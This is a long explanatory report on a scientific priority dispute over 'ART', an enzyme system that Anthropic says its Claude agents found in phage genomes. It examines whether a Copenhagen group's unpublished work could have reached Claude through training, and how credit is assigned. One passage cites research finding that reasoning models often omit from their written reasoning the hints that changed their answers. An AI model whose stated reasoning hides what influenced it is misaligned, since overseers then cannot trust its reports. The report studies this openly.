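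Annotation software marks the genes in a new genome and compares each one with known proteins. It usually recognises a reverse transcriptase, even in an unfamiliar virus, because these enzymes have several stretches that vary little. If the neighbouring gene resembles nothing known, the software labels it a "hypothetical protein". It usually leaves the DNA between genes unlabelled. A study that only published such a genome would therefore have identified ART's enzyme as a reverse transcriptase, listed its partner gene as a hypothetical protein, and included the array without a label.

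The enzyme might also appear in surveys of jumbo phages. *Jumbo Phages*, published in the journal Viruses in 2021, compared 224 of them. The researchers analysed protein sequences and structures in depth, and described several ways of countering bacterial defences for the first time. Reverse transcriptases often take part in the conflict between phages and bacteria, so the researchers had reason to include them. The paper's conclusions mention neither reverse transcriptases nor repeats, though the supporting material could list the enzyme. Anyone with the sequence of ART's enzyme could check by comparing it with the proteins of those 224 phages.

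### What Shipman's remark covers

"Many of us know about these systems," Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes and the University of California, San Francisco, told The New York Times, according to Bot Mutiny. His laboratory develops retrons as tools for genome editing and carried out the experimental census of retrons.

It isn't clear what he meant by "these systems". Biologists normally use "system" for an enzyme together with the genes or RNAs that work with it, so he probably meant more than the enzyme alone. But retrons and the DRT defence enzymes are systems too, and he may have meant the whole class of reverse transcriptases that work with a neighbouring RNA. He doesn't mention repeats or give a date in the quotation. Mestre was more specific, telling the same newspaper that his group had been aware of "these repeats".

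If Shipman meant only the enzyme, he was repeating what Anthropic had already conceded. If he meant the enzyme with its array, Claude was not the first to notice the combination. Anthropic's reply to the Times doesn't show which he meant. The company said it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system", which could be true even if other laboratories had seen the array but not published it.

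Other outside scientists criticised the announcement on different grounds. Recul reports that Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results preliminary and told CNN that they don't explain what is happening. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin said AI systems are good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field", and pointed out that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Neither is quoted as having seen the array before, but the reporters may not have asked, so this is only weak evidence that they hadn't.

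So far, then, only Shipman and Mestre support Shipman's "many of us", but the claim is still believable. Researchers who sort through reverse transcriptases see a lot of odd neighbouring DNA, and a row of repeats with no known function is hard to turn into a paper. The widely shared post reported in *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* argued that finding such clusters is often the easy part. If that is right, many of them probably remain unpublished in laboratory files.

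"Many of us" could refer to a few connected laboratories rather than many that found the systems independently. Alejandro González-Delgado, who wrote the 2020 retron survey with Mestre, is also an author of the census from Shipman's laboratory. This doesn't mean that Shipman learned of the systems from Mestre's colleagues, but specialists in a small field talk to one another.

### The Stanford system

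According to TechCrunch, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that researchers at Stanford had already found a system "in some ways similar" to ART. Bot Mutiny, which relays TechCrunch's report, doesn't name the system or the team.

One candidate is Alex Gao's laboratory, though this is a guess. He is the Linyi Gao who led the 2020 experiments on defence-associated reverse transcriptases and co-wrote Mestre's 2022 survey. He also co-wrote the DRT2 study, *Phage-triggered reverse transcription assembles a toxic repetitive gene from a non-coding RNA*, which lists two Stanford departments among its affiliations.

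Gao has also worked on DRT3, a bacterial defence system with two reverse transcriptases. *Reverse transcriptases challenge the central dogma of biology, again* (2026), a commentary in the journal Cell, describes what appears to be the same system. The two enzymes together make double-stranded DNA. One copies a non-coding RNA in the usual way, while the other uses its own amino acids to set the order of the DNA letters.

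A third system, DRT10, also links reverse transcriptases with repeats, though it is not a Stanford candidate. According to *Antiviral reverse transcriptases reveal the evolutionary origin of telomerase*, the DRT10 enzyme works with a non-coding RNA to make DNA that repeats a short sequence. The RNA's sequence and structure determine how the enzyme adds each repeat.

| System | Found in | Reverse transcriptases | Non-coding RNA | DNA the enzymes make | Array in the genome |
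|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Mainly jumbo phages | One | A set of different RNAs | Unknown | Yes, in units of about 200 letters |
| DRT2 | Bacteria | One | One | Repeats that form a gene for a toxic protein | None described |
| DRT3 | Bacteria | Two | One | Double-stranded DNA | None described |
| DRT10 | Bacteria | One | One | Short repeats | None described |

Like ART, all three bacterial systems have a reverse transcriptase and a non-coding RNA, but they lack ART's most distinctive part, the array that produces a set of different RNAs. If Amodei was thinking of DRT2 or DRT3, his acknowledgement does not contradict Anthropic's narrow claim, because the company never said Claude was first to find a reverse transcriptase that works with RNA.

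He may have meant something closer to ART. In the passage Manney quoted, Anthropic called the few known systems that share ART's features "programmable", which here means that researchers can redirect them by changing their RNA. DRT2 and DRT3 are defence systems, not established editing tools, so they don't fit that description well. If the Stanford system has an array beside a reverse transcriptase, ART would be a new example of an arrangement biologists already knew. TechCrunch's phrase "in some ways similar" is too vague to show how close the match is.

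### Were the repeats visible all along?

The repeats were in public data before Claude looked, since it read only sequences already in a database. There is a lot of such data. *Large-scale genomic analysis of jumbo phages* describes a collection of 10,754 jumbo-phage genomes that the researchers compiled from public viral databases and from DNA that other teams had extracted from the environment.

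Some of these genomes may not show an array properly. Most sequencing machines read DNA in short pieces, and software joins the pieces where they overlap. The researchers suspected that jumbo-phage genomes often stay in fragments, which makes them harder to detect. One ART unit is about as long as a typical short read, so if neighbouring units are very similar, the software may merge them or stop joining there. Genomes from individually grown and sequenced phages are more likely to contain the whole array.

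One such phage, vB_SauM-UFV_DC4 (DC4 for short), infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria. It is only an example, because Constantin doesn't name the *Staphylococcus* phage in which the array's RNA reached 8% of the total, and DC4 may not carry ART at all. But the published study of DC4, *Genomic and proteomic characterization of vB_SauM-UFV_DC4, a novel Staphylococcus jumbo phage*, gives a good idea of what experts look for in a new genome.

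The researchers found at least nine genes for RNA polymerases, the enzymes that copy DNA into RNA, and inferred that DC4 doesn't depend entirely on the bacterium to switch on its genes. They also found an intein, a piece of protein that cuts itself out of a larger one. It was 96.4% identical to inteins in the phages PALS2, Madawaska and MarsHill, which suggested that the phages had inherited it from a common ancestor. Recognising ART would take roughly the same steps of spotting an unusual feature, comparing it across related viruses and drawing a conclusion about its history.

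They still left many of DC4's proteins uncharacterised. Standard software was of limited help because two programs gave conflicting predictions about whether the phage always kills its host or can lie dormant inside it. The researchers suggested that the programs had been trained on too narrow a set of phages and that developers should add jumbo phages to the training data. A careful team can therefore publish a complete genome and study parts of it closely without investigating everything unusual in it.

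A row of repeats is not hard to find once someone suspects it is there. One old method is the dot plot, in which a biologist writes the same DNA sequence along the top and side of a grid and marks every match. The sequence matches itself along one diagonal line, and an array with 200-letter units adds parallel lines 200 letters apart. Free programs can find such arrays automatically. Programs designed to find CRISPR are less likely to flag ART, because they usually look for repeats of a few dozen letters separated by unrelated DNA.

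Many genomes contain repeats, so a single row of them gives a researcher little reason to look further. A row becomes interesting when it appears beside the same kind of enzyme in several phages, because repeats that did nothing would probably have disappeared from some of them. To recognise ART, someone had to look at the right stretch of DNA, find the same arrangement in related viruses and conclude that the parts might work together. A public database contains the sequences needed for this, but a sequence's presence there doesn't show that anyone has done it.

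Recognising the arrangement does not explain its function. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London, whom Recul quotes, thinks the agents did use their own judgment about what mattered in the data. He also says that most of the work lies between finding an "interesting pattern" and producing "useful knowledge". By that standard, nobody has made much progress on ART, including anyone who saw it before Claude did.

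### How prior knowledge affects each claim

Anthropic's narrow claim was that Claude appeared to be the first to *notice* the array and partner gene. Scientists can notice something without publishing it, so the claim would be wrong if Shipman or anyone he had in mind had already seen the array beside the enzyme, even if Claude had found it without help. Anthropic's later statement that it knew of no *published* work is easier to defend, but it would only make Anthropic the first to describe ART in public, which is less than its announcement implied.

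Shipman's remark supports Mestre somewhat, because it makes it more plausible that specialists knew about ART before September 2026. But it also weakens any suggestion that his group alone discovered the system. The enzyme was already in earlier studies, the sequences were public, and other laboratories had the skills to find the array. Even a 2022 file describing all three parts would show only that his Copenhagen group was ahead of Anthropic, since another group might have seen them sooner.

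Mestre says his group's finding and Anthropic's are essentially the same. That could be true even if several other laboratories had found the same thing, and he has not claimed in the published interviews to be the only person who knew. Shipman could clarify a lot by saying whether he had seen the repeats and, if so, in which phage and when.

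## Could the group's unpublished work have reached Claude?

No public evidence shows that the group's unpublished work informed Claude's search, but it was possible in principle. The group put unpublished work into Claude, and Anthropic's terms have allowed the company to train on some users' conversations since 2025. If the work did inform the search, Anthropic's result was not independent, and the company gave Claude credit partly owed to Mestre and his colleagues. Otherwise, two teams found ART separately and the dispute is only about dates.

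### What the group gave Claude

Mestre told The New York Times that the group had used Anthropic's models regularly for the past three years, according to Anadolu Ajansı. The group would therefore have started around autumn 2023, about a year after he says he first saw the enzymes. The group used the models for code and manuscript drafts, and he kept dissertation drafts and analyses of the disputed systems on a private Claude account.

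He gave more detail in October, in Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un "keşfettiği" buluş üzerinde yıllardır çalışan biyolog, "otonom keşif" tanımına şüpheyle yaklaşıyor*. He said he had used Claude heavily, including for scientific analyses and conversations about unpublished work. Extensions also gave Claude access to parts of his research environment, such as Slack messages and the Google Drive that held the group's projects. Claude could therefore have read files that nobody had pasted into a chat.

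Claude can use text it is given to answer a question, but reading that text doesn't change its weights (the numbers that store what a model learned in training). Copies of Claude working for other people can't see the text either. The group's work could therefore have reached Anthropic's agents only if the company later trained a model on it, or if someone who had seen it passed it on.

Mestre hasn't said publicly when the repeats first came up in a conversation with Claude. If the group noticed them only in the summer of 2025, most of its earlier chats could have revealed the enzyme but not the array. He also hasn't said what kind of account he had. "Private" might mean a personal subscription, or only that nobody else could see it. His colleagues may have had their own accounts with different settings.

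### What Mestre suspects

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes Mestre's concern that "this information was used to train future versions of the models." He told the Times he thought it was important to raise the possibility. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and he told CNN he couldn't demonstrate that it had.

The headline of Martínez Ron's article in elDiario.es was stronger. It included the words "suspects that AI has stolen his ideas", in Spanish, but quoted Mestre only as saying that he will leave Claude and recommends looking for alternatives. *Media Monitor* also reported that he was giving up Claude despite Anthropic's denial.

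By October he objected most firmly to the word "autonomous". He told Anadolu Ajansı that he couldn't say for certain whether Claude had drawn on his unpublished research, but that he seriously questioned calling the result an autonomous AI discovery. He said that Anthropic had given Claude a narrow biological problem and that experts had already computed the dataset it analysed. He would call the result AI-assisted science even if Claude had worked entirely independently of his research, but he also said that his team's work might have steered Claude towards the result.

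He suspects a connection because the two findings overlap so closely. He told the agency that they involve the same genes in the same viruses, not just similar families of proteins. This is more specific than his remark to CNN, and if it is correct, the jumbotrons and ART are the same thing. The overlap is much weaker evidence of copying, because Mestre said in the same interview that most of the genomic data behind his work came from public databases. Two teams that search the same public genomes for the same kind of enzyme should find the same genes in the same viruses.

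### What Anthropic denied

In its reply to the Times, Anthropic said that Claude was "not trained on any user transcripts" and that the company's molecular biology team had no access to them.

The first denial covers all users, not only Mestre. But Claude is a series of models, and the statement, as Bot Mutiny and Anadolu Ajansı report it, doesn't specify a version. It can't be true of every version, because Anthropic listed data from users who had opted in among the training material for Claude Opus 4 in the system card, the technical document it published with that model in May 2025. The company presumably meant Claude Mythos 5, the model that ran the search.

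In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that it had trained the model on public web material, public and private datasets, and synthetic data produced by other models. It no longer listed users' conversations. This fits the denial, but the card doesn't rule out their use, and "private datasets" could include them.

Something from a chat could also have reached Mythos 5 indirectly, through the synthetic data. If an earlier Claude model had trained on the chat and then written text for Mythos 5 to learn from, that text could have included something from the chat, and Anthropic could still truthfully say that it hadn't trained Mythos 5 on transcripts. But this seems unlikely, because the earlier model would have had to learn an obscure finding about phages and then reproduce it, and Mythos 5 would have had to learn it from that text.

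### What Anthropic's terms allow

Until August 2025, Anthropic did not normally train its models on consumer chats unless the user gave permission, for example by sending feedback. On 28 August it announced new terms for Free, Pro and Max users, including those who used its programming tool Claude Code through these accounts. Users had until 8 October to choose whether the company could train on their conversations.

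The training switch was already on in the window announcing the change, so a user who accepted without looking closely would have agreed to training. Users can turn it off later in their privacy settings, but that doesn't remove their conversations from models Anthropic has already trained. The permission covers new chats and any old ones the user reopens. Anthropic keeps the data for up to five years if the user allows training, compared with 30 days under the older rule.

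The change did not apply to commercial customers, such as companies on Team and Enterprise plans, universities with an education plan, and developers who pay to connect their own software to Claude. If the University of Copenhagen had supplied Mestre's account under such a plan, Anthropic's terms would not have allowed the company to train on his chats by default.

Anthropic also said that it would not train on raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless someone copied it into the conversation. So most of what Claude could reach through Mestre's extensions should have been excluded from training, even if he had left the switch on. But with the switch on, Anthropic could have trained on any passage he pasted into a chat, and presumably on Claude's own summary of a file, since that would be part of the chat.

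The terms and the denial are consistent for Mythos 5 if Anthropic had permission to use some consumer chats but didn't use them for that model. The terms establish only what the company may do. To learn what it did, the public has to rely on Anthropic's word and a system card with a short list of broad categories.

Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, so a chat from the autumn of 2025 could have been early enough to use in training it. By Mestre's account, the group knew about the repeats by September 2025, as the new terms were coming in. His earlier chats would mostly have fallen under the older rule, unless he reopened them.

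### Would Claude have remembered?

Even if Anthropic had trained Mythos 5 on Mestre's chats, the model might not have retained the finding. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) shows that models reproduce a passage far more readily if it appeared many times in their training data. A few conversations in Copenhagen would be a tiny part of Mythos 5's training data, and Anthropic says it removed duplicates. But the paper also shows that larger models memorise more, and Mestre may have pasted in successive drafts of the same chapter that were too different to count as duplicates.

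How the agent found the array is better evidence. According to the session transcripts, it noticed the repeats while reading raw DNA and searched the literature only afterwards. If Mythos 5 had already known that these enzymes sit beside arrays, we might expect an agent to have looked for arrays in jumbo phages early in the run.

Mythos 5 has internal signals that respond to repeated DNA, so it could have detected the array from the repeats in the sequence alone. Access to an unpublished dissertation isn't needed to explain how it found them.

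But this doesn't prove independence. The signals would respond to the array whether or not the model had learned about it before. Earlier exposure could also have made an agent more inclined to read the DNA around this enzyme than around thousands of others, or to treat the repeats as important once it had seen them. Similarly, a biologist who has heard a rumour about a gene may look at it more carefully and still honestly report spotting something by eye.

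The transcripts wouldn't necessarily reveal such an influence. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and examined cases where a hint changed a model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much older model, mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. A model would probably find it even harder to report the influence of something it read in training than that of a hint in the question, because it usually has no record of where it learned something.

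It seems unlikely that Claude was trained on the group's chats. Anthropic has explicitly denied it, the system card is consistent with the denial, and the agent had an ordinary way to find the array. The main reason not to rule it out is that all of this evidence comes from Anthropic.

### Could someone at Anthropic have read the chats?

Anthropic's second denial concerns the possibility that one of its scientists got an idea by reading a customer's drafts. Nobody has produced evidence of this, and Mestre doesn't allege it.

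A very broad search would also have been a strange choice for someone who knew about ART from Mestre's drafts, since they could have told Claude to search jumbo phages. Anthropic's team ran such a search, and the method it had designed for it didn't find the array. Anthropic also sells Claude to businesses that trust it with their secrets, so using the drafts would have risked a great deal for an enzyme of unknown function.

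The denial covers only Anthropic's molecular biology team, though. Anthropic says its employees can't read users' conversations by default, but it makes exceptions, including for staff who enforce its rules on misuse. It screens conversations for dangerous biology, and a long exchange about virus genes could plausibly have set off a false alarm. A safety reviewer might then have seen some of Mestre's work, but would have been unlikely to recognise a new enzyme system in it and would have had little reason to tell the biologists.

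It is also unclear who belongs to the molecular biology team. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that its new way of working required "a single team working on everything from training Claude in biology" to running experiments. People who train models often work with training data. If that data had included users' chats, it would be harder to maintain that the team had no access, so the second denial partly depends on the first.

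### How much did the scientists contribute?

A much more ordinary explanation, with better evidence for it, is that the scientists already had the knowledge or Claude had learned it from published papers.

Anthropic's descriptions of the human role differ slightly. Bot Mutiny quotes the web announcement as saying the scientists' "involvement was limited to the initial prompt and the lab work." Dario Amodei wrote that the system was found "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude." The September report divides the work into two phases. In the first, the search ran "without human intervention" and ended when people received the agents' written reports. In the second, "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code."

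Besides the prompt and the lab work, that second phase required people to decide which of the 19 reports to pursue, which may have been the most important decision they made. An expert who reads 19 short descriptions of odd enzymes will recognise some as dull and others as promising. Ilya Finkelstein's point that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists applies more to this decision than to the run itself.

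The scientists also narrowed the search before it began. According to Anadolu Ajansı's account of the announcement, they told the agents to look for new and interesting reverse transcriptases in a large database. That family was a promising choice because biologists already knew that these enzymes often work with neighbouring genes and RNAs. Mestre is right that experts had chosen the area Claude searched.

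The brief explains why Claude was looking at reverse transcriptases, but nothing in the reported wording would have led an agent to ART in particular. It doesn't mention jumbo phages, repeats or arrays. The word "interesting" left the agent to decide what deserved attention, and no person was helping the agent when it found the array.

Specialists hear about one another's projects at conferences and from former colleagues, so the team might have heard about the group's unpublished work that way. Seth Shipman said that many in the field knew about such systems. A team member who had heard of a strange array in jumbo phages might have chosen reverse transcriptases for that reason, or picked the ART report out of the 19 more readily. This is speculation, and nobody has named a talk or conversation in which the team could have learned of the work.

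Mestre's 2022 survey of reverse transcriptases, unlike his group's unpublished work, is free to read online, so Mythos 5 was probably trained on it, and the agents could have found it when they searched the literature. If his research helped Claude at all, it was most likely through papers he had published for others to use. That would weaken the claim that Claude worked alone, but Anthropic's result would still be independent of his unpublished finding.

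### An earlier case at Google

In February 2025 José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, had a similar shock. His group had spent years trying to work out how pieces of bacterial DNA called capsid-forming PICIs had spread to many kinds of bacteria. These pieces spread by making virus-like particles, but as Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?* explains, they carry genes for a virus's head and not for the tail it needs to get into a cell.

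The group had worked out that the heads attach to tails from different phages, but hadn't yet published this. The researchers put the question to Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses, and within two days it ranked the same answer first. Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and Google told him it didn't.

A less mysterious explanation came out later, when New Scientist reported that the group had published a paper in 2023 on how these pieces of DNA steal phage tails, and had given it to the system along with their question. In 2023 the researchers thought the heads took tails only from phages infecting the same cell, so the remaining step was to realise that the heads could also use tails from elsewhere. Penadés told the magazine that everything had already been published, but in separate pieces, which the system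 put together. Cognitive Revolution similarly credits the answer to an analysis of the literature.

The case is a good reason not to infer copying from a striking match. A scientist who has worked on a problem for years knows how hard the last step was, and may underestimate how much of the work leading up to it is already public. The same could be true of ART, since earlier studies had identified its enzyme and public databases contained the arrays.

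Mestre's suspicion had a firmer basis from the start than Penadés's, because he had spent years putting his work into the product of the company he is now questioning. Penadés had no particular reason to think that Google had seen his result. But as far as anyone has reported, Anthropic's agents had much less of a hint than the co-scientist did. Penadés's group gave the co-scientist the exact question and a paper with most of the answer, while Anthropic's agents had only a general brief and a huge database.

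### What could settle it

Mestre and his colleagues could make the quickest progress by saying which kind of account each of them had, whether the training switch was on, and when they last changed it. If every account was commercial or had the switch off, Anthropic could have trained on the chats only by breaking its own terms, apart from small exceptions such as conversations that a user sent in as feedback. If any was a personal account with the switch on, Anthropic could have trained on that account's chats, but this would not show that it did.

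He could also export his conversations and look for the first one that mentions the repeats. If it is later than Mythos 5's newest training data, the model can't have learned about the array from him. If it is earlier, he would also have a dated record of the finding. He would need to export the conversations before deleting any in protest, because Anthropic may delete its copies within weeks.

Mestre could also use European law. Anthropic provides its models in Europe through an Irish company, and under the EU's data protection rules he can ask that company what personal data it holds about him and what it has used the data for. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The official template includes a question about whether the developer trained the model on users' interactions with it. If Anthropic answered "no" for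 Mythos 5, it would be repeating what it told the Times, but in a document that a regulator can check.

An audit of the training data would be more decisive. Mestre could give an outside auditor his drafts, and Anthropic could let the auditor search everything it used to train Mythos 5, including the synthetic data. The auditor could search for the nickname "jumbotron" near "reverse transcriptase", since alone it usually means a giant screen in a stadium. The auditor could also check Anthropic's access logs to see whether any employee had opened the group's conversations. Neither side would have to publish anything confidential.

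Researchers could also ask Mythos 5, with web search turned off, what a jumbotron is in phage biology. Anthropic finished the model before the dispute began, so it can't have picked up the nickname from news stories. A correct answer would be very hard to reconcile with Anthropic's denial, unless the group had used the word in public. A failure would mean less, because a model can be influenced by text that it can't recite. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), by Duan, Suri and colleagues, found that statistical tests for whether a model was trained on a given passage mostly did little better than guessing.

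Outsiders would struggle to run even the simple version. The public model, Fable 5, has the same weights as Mythos 5, but Anthropic added filters that send many biology questions to an older Claude model, so the older model might answer instead. Anthropic would have to give testers access to Mythos 5. It could also repeat the search with a model trained before the group discussed the repeats with Claude. If that model picked out the same array from the same data, Mestre's chats could not have been necessary for the discovery.

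## Who was first, by the rules scientists use?

Anthropic was the first to publish an account of the enzyme, the partner gene and the repeat array together. But if Mestre's dates are right, his group found the enzyme in 2022 and knew about the array by September 2025, before Anthropic had a biology team. Scientists settle such cases by customs that no court or academy enforces, and for ART the customs don't all favour the same side.

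### Why scientists care who was first

The sociologist Robert Merton published the classic account of priority disputes in 1957. Such disputes are common in the history of science. Newton, for example, fought Leibniz over calculus and Hooke over gravity. In Merton's view, scientists give their results away by publishing them and receive recognition in return. He didn't think vanity explained the disputes, since modest scientists fought them too, as did colleagues with nothing to gain. Garfield, in *Ownership Rights in Science*, summarises Merton as holding that recognition by other scientists is central to both rewards and intellectual property in science.

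If Merton was right, it makes sense that publication normally decides priority, because a group that keeps a result to itself hasn't yet given other scientists anything to recognise. Mestre has a lot to lose, because readers may now see anything he publishes on ART as a confirmation of Anthropic's work.

In 1961 Merton proposed that all discoveries are in principle "multiples", made by several people, and that those made only once need a special explanation, according to a passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*. He argued that many multiples leave no trace because scientists who see a rival's paper often drop their own project. The idea is hard to test, since a supporter can always say that a lone discoverer had rivals who gave up, but it fits ART well. The sequences were public, and specialists already knew that reverse transcriptases often work with neighbouring genes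 and RNAs. If Mestre had kept quiet, outsiders would have counted ART as a discovery made once.

### Four rules

Scientists use roughly four rules to assign credit:

- It goes to whoever first made the finding public.
- It goes to whoever has the earliest dated private record of the finding.
- It goes to whoever first recognised why the finding mattered.
- People who made the finding independently share it.

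Public disclosure is the usual test because anyone can check it. In *Priority of discovery in the life sciences*, Vale and Hyman divide priority into disclosure, when scientists make a finding public, and validation, when others judge whether it is correct and important. Journal papers traditionally did both at once, so biologists could wait months for a public date while reviewers read their work. They can get one within days by posting a preprint.

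Anthropic disclosed ART on its own site on 23 September 2026 and on bioRxiv on 11 October. A preprint server is normally the better record because it dates each version and keeps the old ones, whereas a company can edit its own pages. The 18-day gap makes no difference here because Constantin described all three parts of ART in a news story on 23 September.

Scientists can also date a finding without revealing it. In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as a jumble of letters. Two years later he gave the solution, Latin for "as the extension, so the force". Researchers today can publish a hash, a short code computed from a file, and release the file later to show that it hasn't changed.

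A letter can also serve as evidence of who was first. When Alfred Russel Wallace sent Charles Darwin his theory of natural selection in 1858, Darwin had published nothing on the subject. Darwin's friends presented both men's work together at a scientific society in London, including part of an essay Darwin had written in 1844 and a letter he had sent to the American botanist Asa Gray in September 1857. Because Gray had received the letter, its date didn't depend on Darwin's word alone. But Wallace hadn't published yet either. Once a rival has published, the rival usually keeps the credit, though someone with an earlier private record may get a mention.

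Mestre's conversations with Claude may be a modern equivalent of Darwin's letter. In Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), he called for researchers to have auditable control over which connected services an AI agent can reach. He wanted to keep unpublished work out of training data, but an audit log could also help establish priority by showing when Claude first opened a file about the repeats.

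Credit for recognising a finding's importance often goes to someone other than the finder. Anthropic's announcement gives the example of Taq polymerase, a Yellowstone bacterium's enzyme that became the basis of PCR, the standard method of copying DNA. Kary Mullis won a Nobel Prize for inventing PCR, but the biologists who first purified the enzyme did not win one.

It can take years to apply this rule, because nobody knows at first what will matter. Gross goes further in *Do disputes over priority tell us anything about science?*, arguing that there is no objective moment of discovery, only "a retrospective social judgment". His example is the quarrel between Roger Guillemin and Andrew Schally over the brain hormone TRF. Their teams worked out its structure within weeks of each other in 1969, and they shared half of the 1977 Nobel Prize in medicine. Both teams had published, which is the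 usual condition for sharing credit.

### How the credit for CRISPR was divided

Anthropic compares ART with CRISPR, whose history shows what happens when the four rules disagree.

In 1987 Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues at Osaka University published the sequence of a gene from the bacterium *E. coli*. Next to the gene they had found five nearly identical stretches of 29 DNA letters, separated by gaps of 32 letters, and they wrote that they didn't know the pattern's biological significance. Biologists still credit them with the first report of CRISPR repeats. A team can therefore get lasting credit for publishing an odd pattern it can't explain, but that credit doesn't extend to the explanation.

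Francisco Mojica was a doctoral student at the University of Alicante when he found similar repeats in a salt-loving microbe. He reported them in 1993. By 2000 he had found them in 20 different microbes and argued that they formed one family. In 2003 he noticed that some of the DNA between the repeats matched viruses, and concluded that the repeats were part of an immune system. Several journals rejected his paper on this, and it didn't appear until February 2005. Two French teams reported the same link later that year.

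Mojica got the credit for recognising what the repeats were, although he hadn't been the first to report them. But if the French papers had come out a few months earlier, he would have been in much the same position as Mestre is now, except that the journals would have had his manuscript on file.

The closest race came in 2012. Virginijus Šikšnys of Vilnius University had shown that the protein Cas9 cuts DNA at a place set by an RNA guide. He sent his paper to the journal Cell on 6 April, and Cell rejected it within a week without peer review. He then submitted it to PNAS on 21 May, and PNAS published it online on 4 September. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier submitted a paper with much the same central result to Science on 8 June, and Science published it on 28 June.

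Šikšnys therefore first submitted his paper two months before Charpentier and Doudna submitted theirs, but published about ten weeks after them. All three scientists shared the 2018 Kavli Prize in nanoscience. The 2020 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went only to Charpentier and Doudna, although the rules allow three winners. The dates may not be the whole reason, because their paper went further by joining two natural RNAs into a single guide that was easier to reprogram.

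PNAS printed the date it received the manuscript, which shows that Šikšnys had his result before the rival paper came out. This protects him from suspicion of copying and explains why people still mention him alongside the winners. Recul doesn't mention any manuscript on ART that Mestre had submitted to a journal.

### The rules applied to ART

Neither side can claim to have published the enzyme first, because Anthropic concedes that earlier studies of a jumbo phage had identified it. The passage Manney quotes from the announcement gives no dates for those studies. If they came out after 2022, Mestre's group may have known about the enzyme earlier, but the jumbo phage researchers would still have published first.

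The partner gene's sequence was already public, but Yoon and colleagues were the first known to publish the claim that it belongs with the enzyme and the array. Mestre gave no separate date for this gene in the reported interviews, so we can't say who privately noticed it first.

Who was first to the array depends on whether we count publication or knowledge. Anthropic published first. Mestre's group knew first if its records confirm what he told The New York Times, though they don't have to go back as far as he says. Anthropic formed its research group in the spring of 2026, so a Copenhagen note about the array from before then would be older than any record that group could have. A note from the summer of 2026 would have to be compared with the date of the Anthropic agents' search, which is also missing. Constantin says how long the search took but not the day it ran.

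It is harder to say who first recognised why the combination mattered. Anthropic publicly pointed to ART's resemblance to a few known systems that handle DNA. Mestre's group may have noticed the same resemblance, but an old file that only listed the repeats wouldn't show that. If "significance" means knowing what the system does, nobody has earned the credit yet, and a third laboratory could still earn it and might get most of the fame.

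Anthropic and the Copenhagen group would share the credit only if the group has a dated record from before 23 September 2026 and Claude's search didn't draw on the group's unpublished work. The search probably didn't, but outsiders can't check. If it did, equal credit would be too generous to Anthropic.

| Part of ART | First to publish | Earliest private record | First to recognise its significance | Shared credit |
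|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme | Earlier jumbo-phage studies | Unclear; Copenhagen claims 2022, but the earlier studies' dates are missing | Unclear; Anthropic called it a new family in 2026 | Neither side can claim to have published it first |
| Partner gene | Anthropic, as part of ART | Unclear; no date from Copenhagen | Nobody knows what it does | Possible, but needs a Copenhagen date |
| Repeat array | Anthropic | Copenhagen, if its records confirm the claim | Anthropic in public; unclear in private | Yes, if the records hold up and Claude's search was independent |
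| All three together | Anthropic | Unclear; no separate date from Copenhagen | Anthropic in public; unclear in private | Possible, on the same conditions |
| RNAs from the array | Other scientists published the data; Anthropic linked them to ART | No specific claim from Copenhagen | Anthropic in public, though their role is unknown | No basis for it yet |
| Function | Nobody | Nobody is known to have one | Nobody | Does not arise |

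### First to publish or first to know?

Anthropic changed its claim within a week. On 23 September it called ART "previously unknown" and, in the passage Manney quotes, wrote that Claude "appears to be the first to notice the system's defining features". Both statements are about who knew of ART. After Mestre objected, Anthropic said only that it knew of no published work that had described ART before, according to Anadolu Ajansı. Private files could not contradict this later statement, because it covers only published work.

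The headline "Claude discovers a novel enzyme system" is ambiguous. Scientists who write "novel" in a paper usually mean that they know of no earlier publication, but most readers of a company's website will take it to mean that nobody knew about the system.

Anthropic has the stronger case on publication. It publicly described all three parts of ART, explained how the agents had found them, and credited earlier researchers with the enzyme. Its scientists had no legitimate way to see other laboratories' unpublished files, and if such files could invalidate a claim of discovery, nobody could safely make one. Until Anthropic published, other biologists couldn't build on whatever Mestre's group knew.

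Mestre's best argument is about the word "discovery". According to Anadolu Ajansı, he told The New York Times that the system was already known, and that what matters is whether Claude reached it by its own reasoning or with some help from his team's work. Anthropic presented ART partly as evidence of what Claude can do, so what people already knew matters as well as what they had published. If specialists had already found the array, then Claude found in 21.5 hours something they already knew about, which would still be impressive, but less so than finding something every human expert had missed.

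Anthropic's comparison with CRISPR also helps his case. The company wrote in its announcement that many revolutionary discoveries "started with a scientist noticing something odd". If noticing counts, it should count even before the scientist publishes.

But "already known" is open to the same objection as "previously unknown". Scientists normally call something known when others can read about it, not when one group has it in its files. They also readily say that two teams discovered the same thing independently, and the second team's work is still a discovery if the first hadn't made its finding public. A dated file from Copenhagen would therefore refute "first to notice", but it wouldn't show that Claude discovered nothing.

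Mestre's objection to "autonomous" concerns how much the scientists had narrowed the search, so it doesn't depend on dates. Yoon and colleagues end their abstract by claiming that language models can "initiate biological discoveries", which is easier to defend than "discovers", regardless of who saw the array first.

### What the Copenhagen group can still publish

Biologists say they have been "scooped" when a rival publishes the same result first. Journals used to reject many scooped papers as no longer new. The non-profit publisher PLOS now offers scooped researchers some protection, on the grounds that a result is more reliable when two teams reach it separately.

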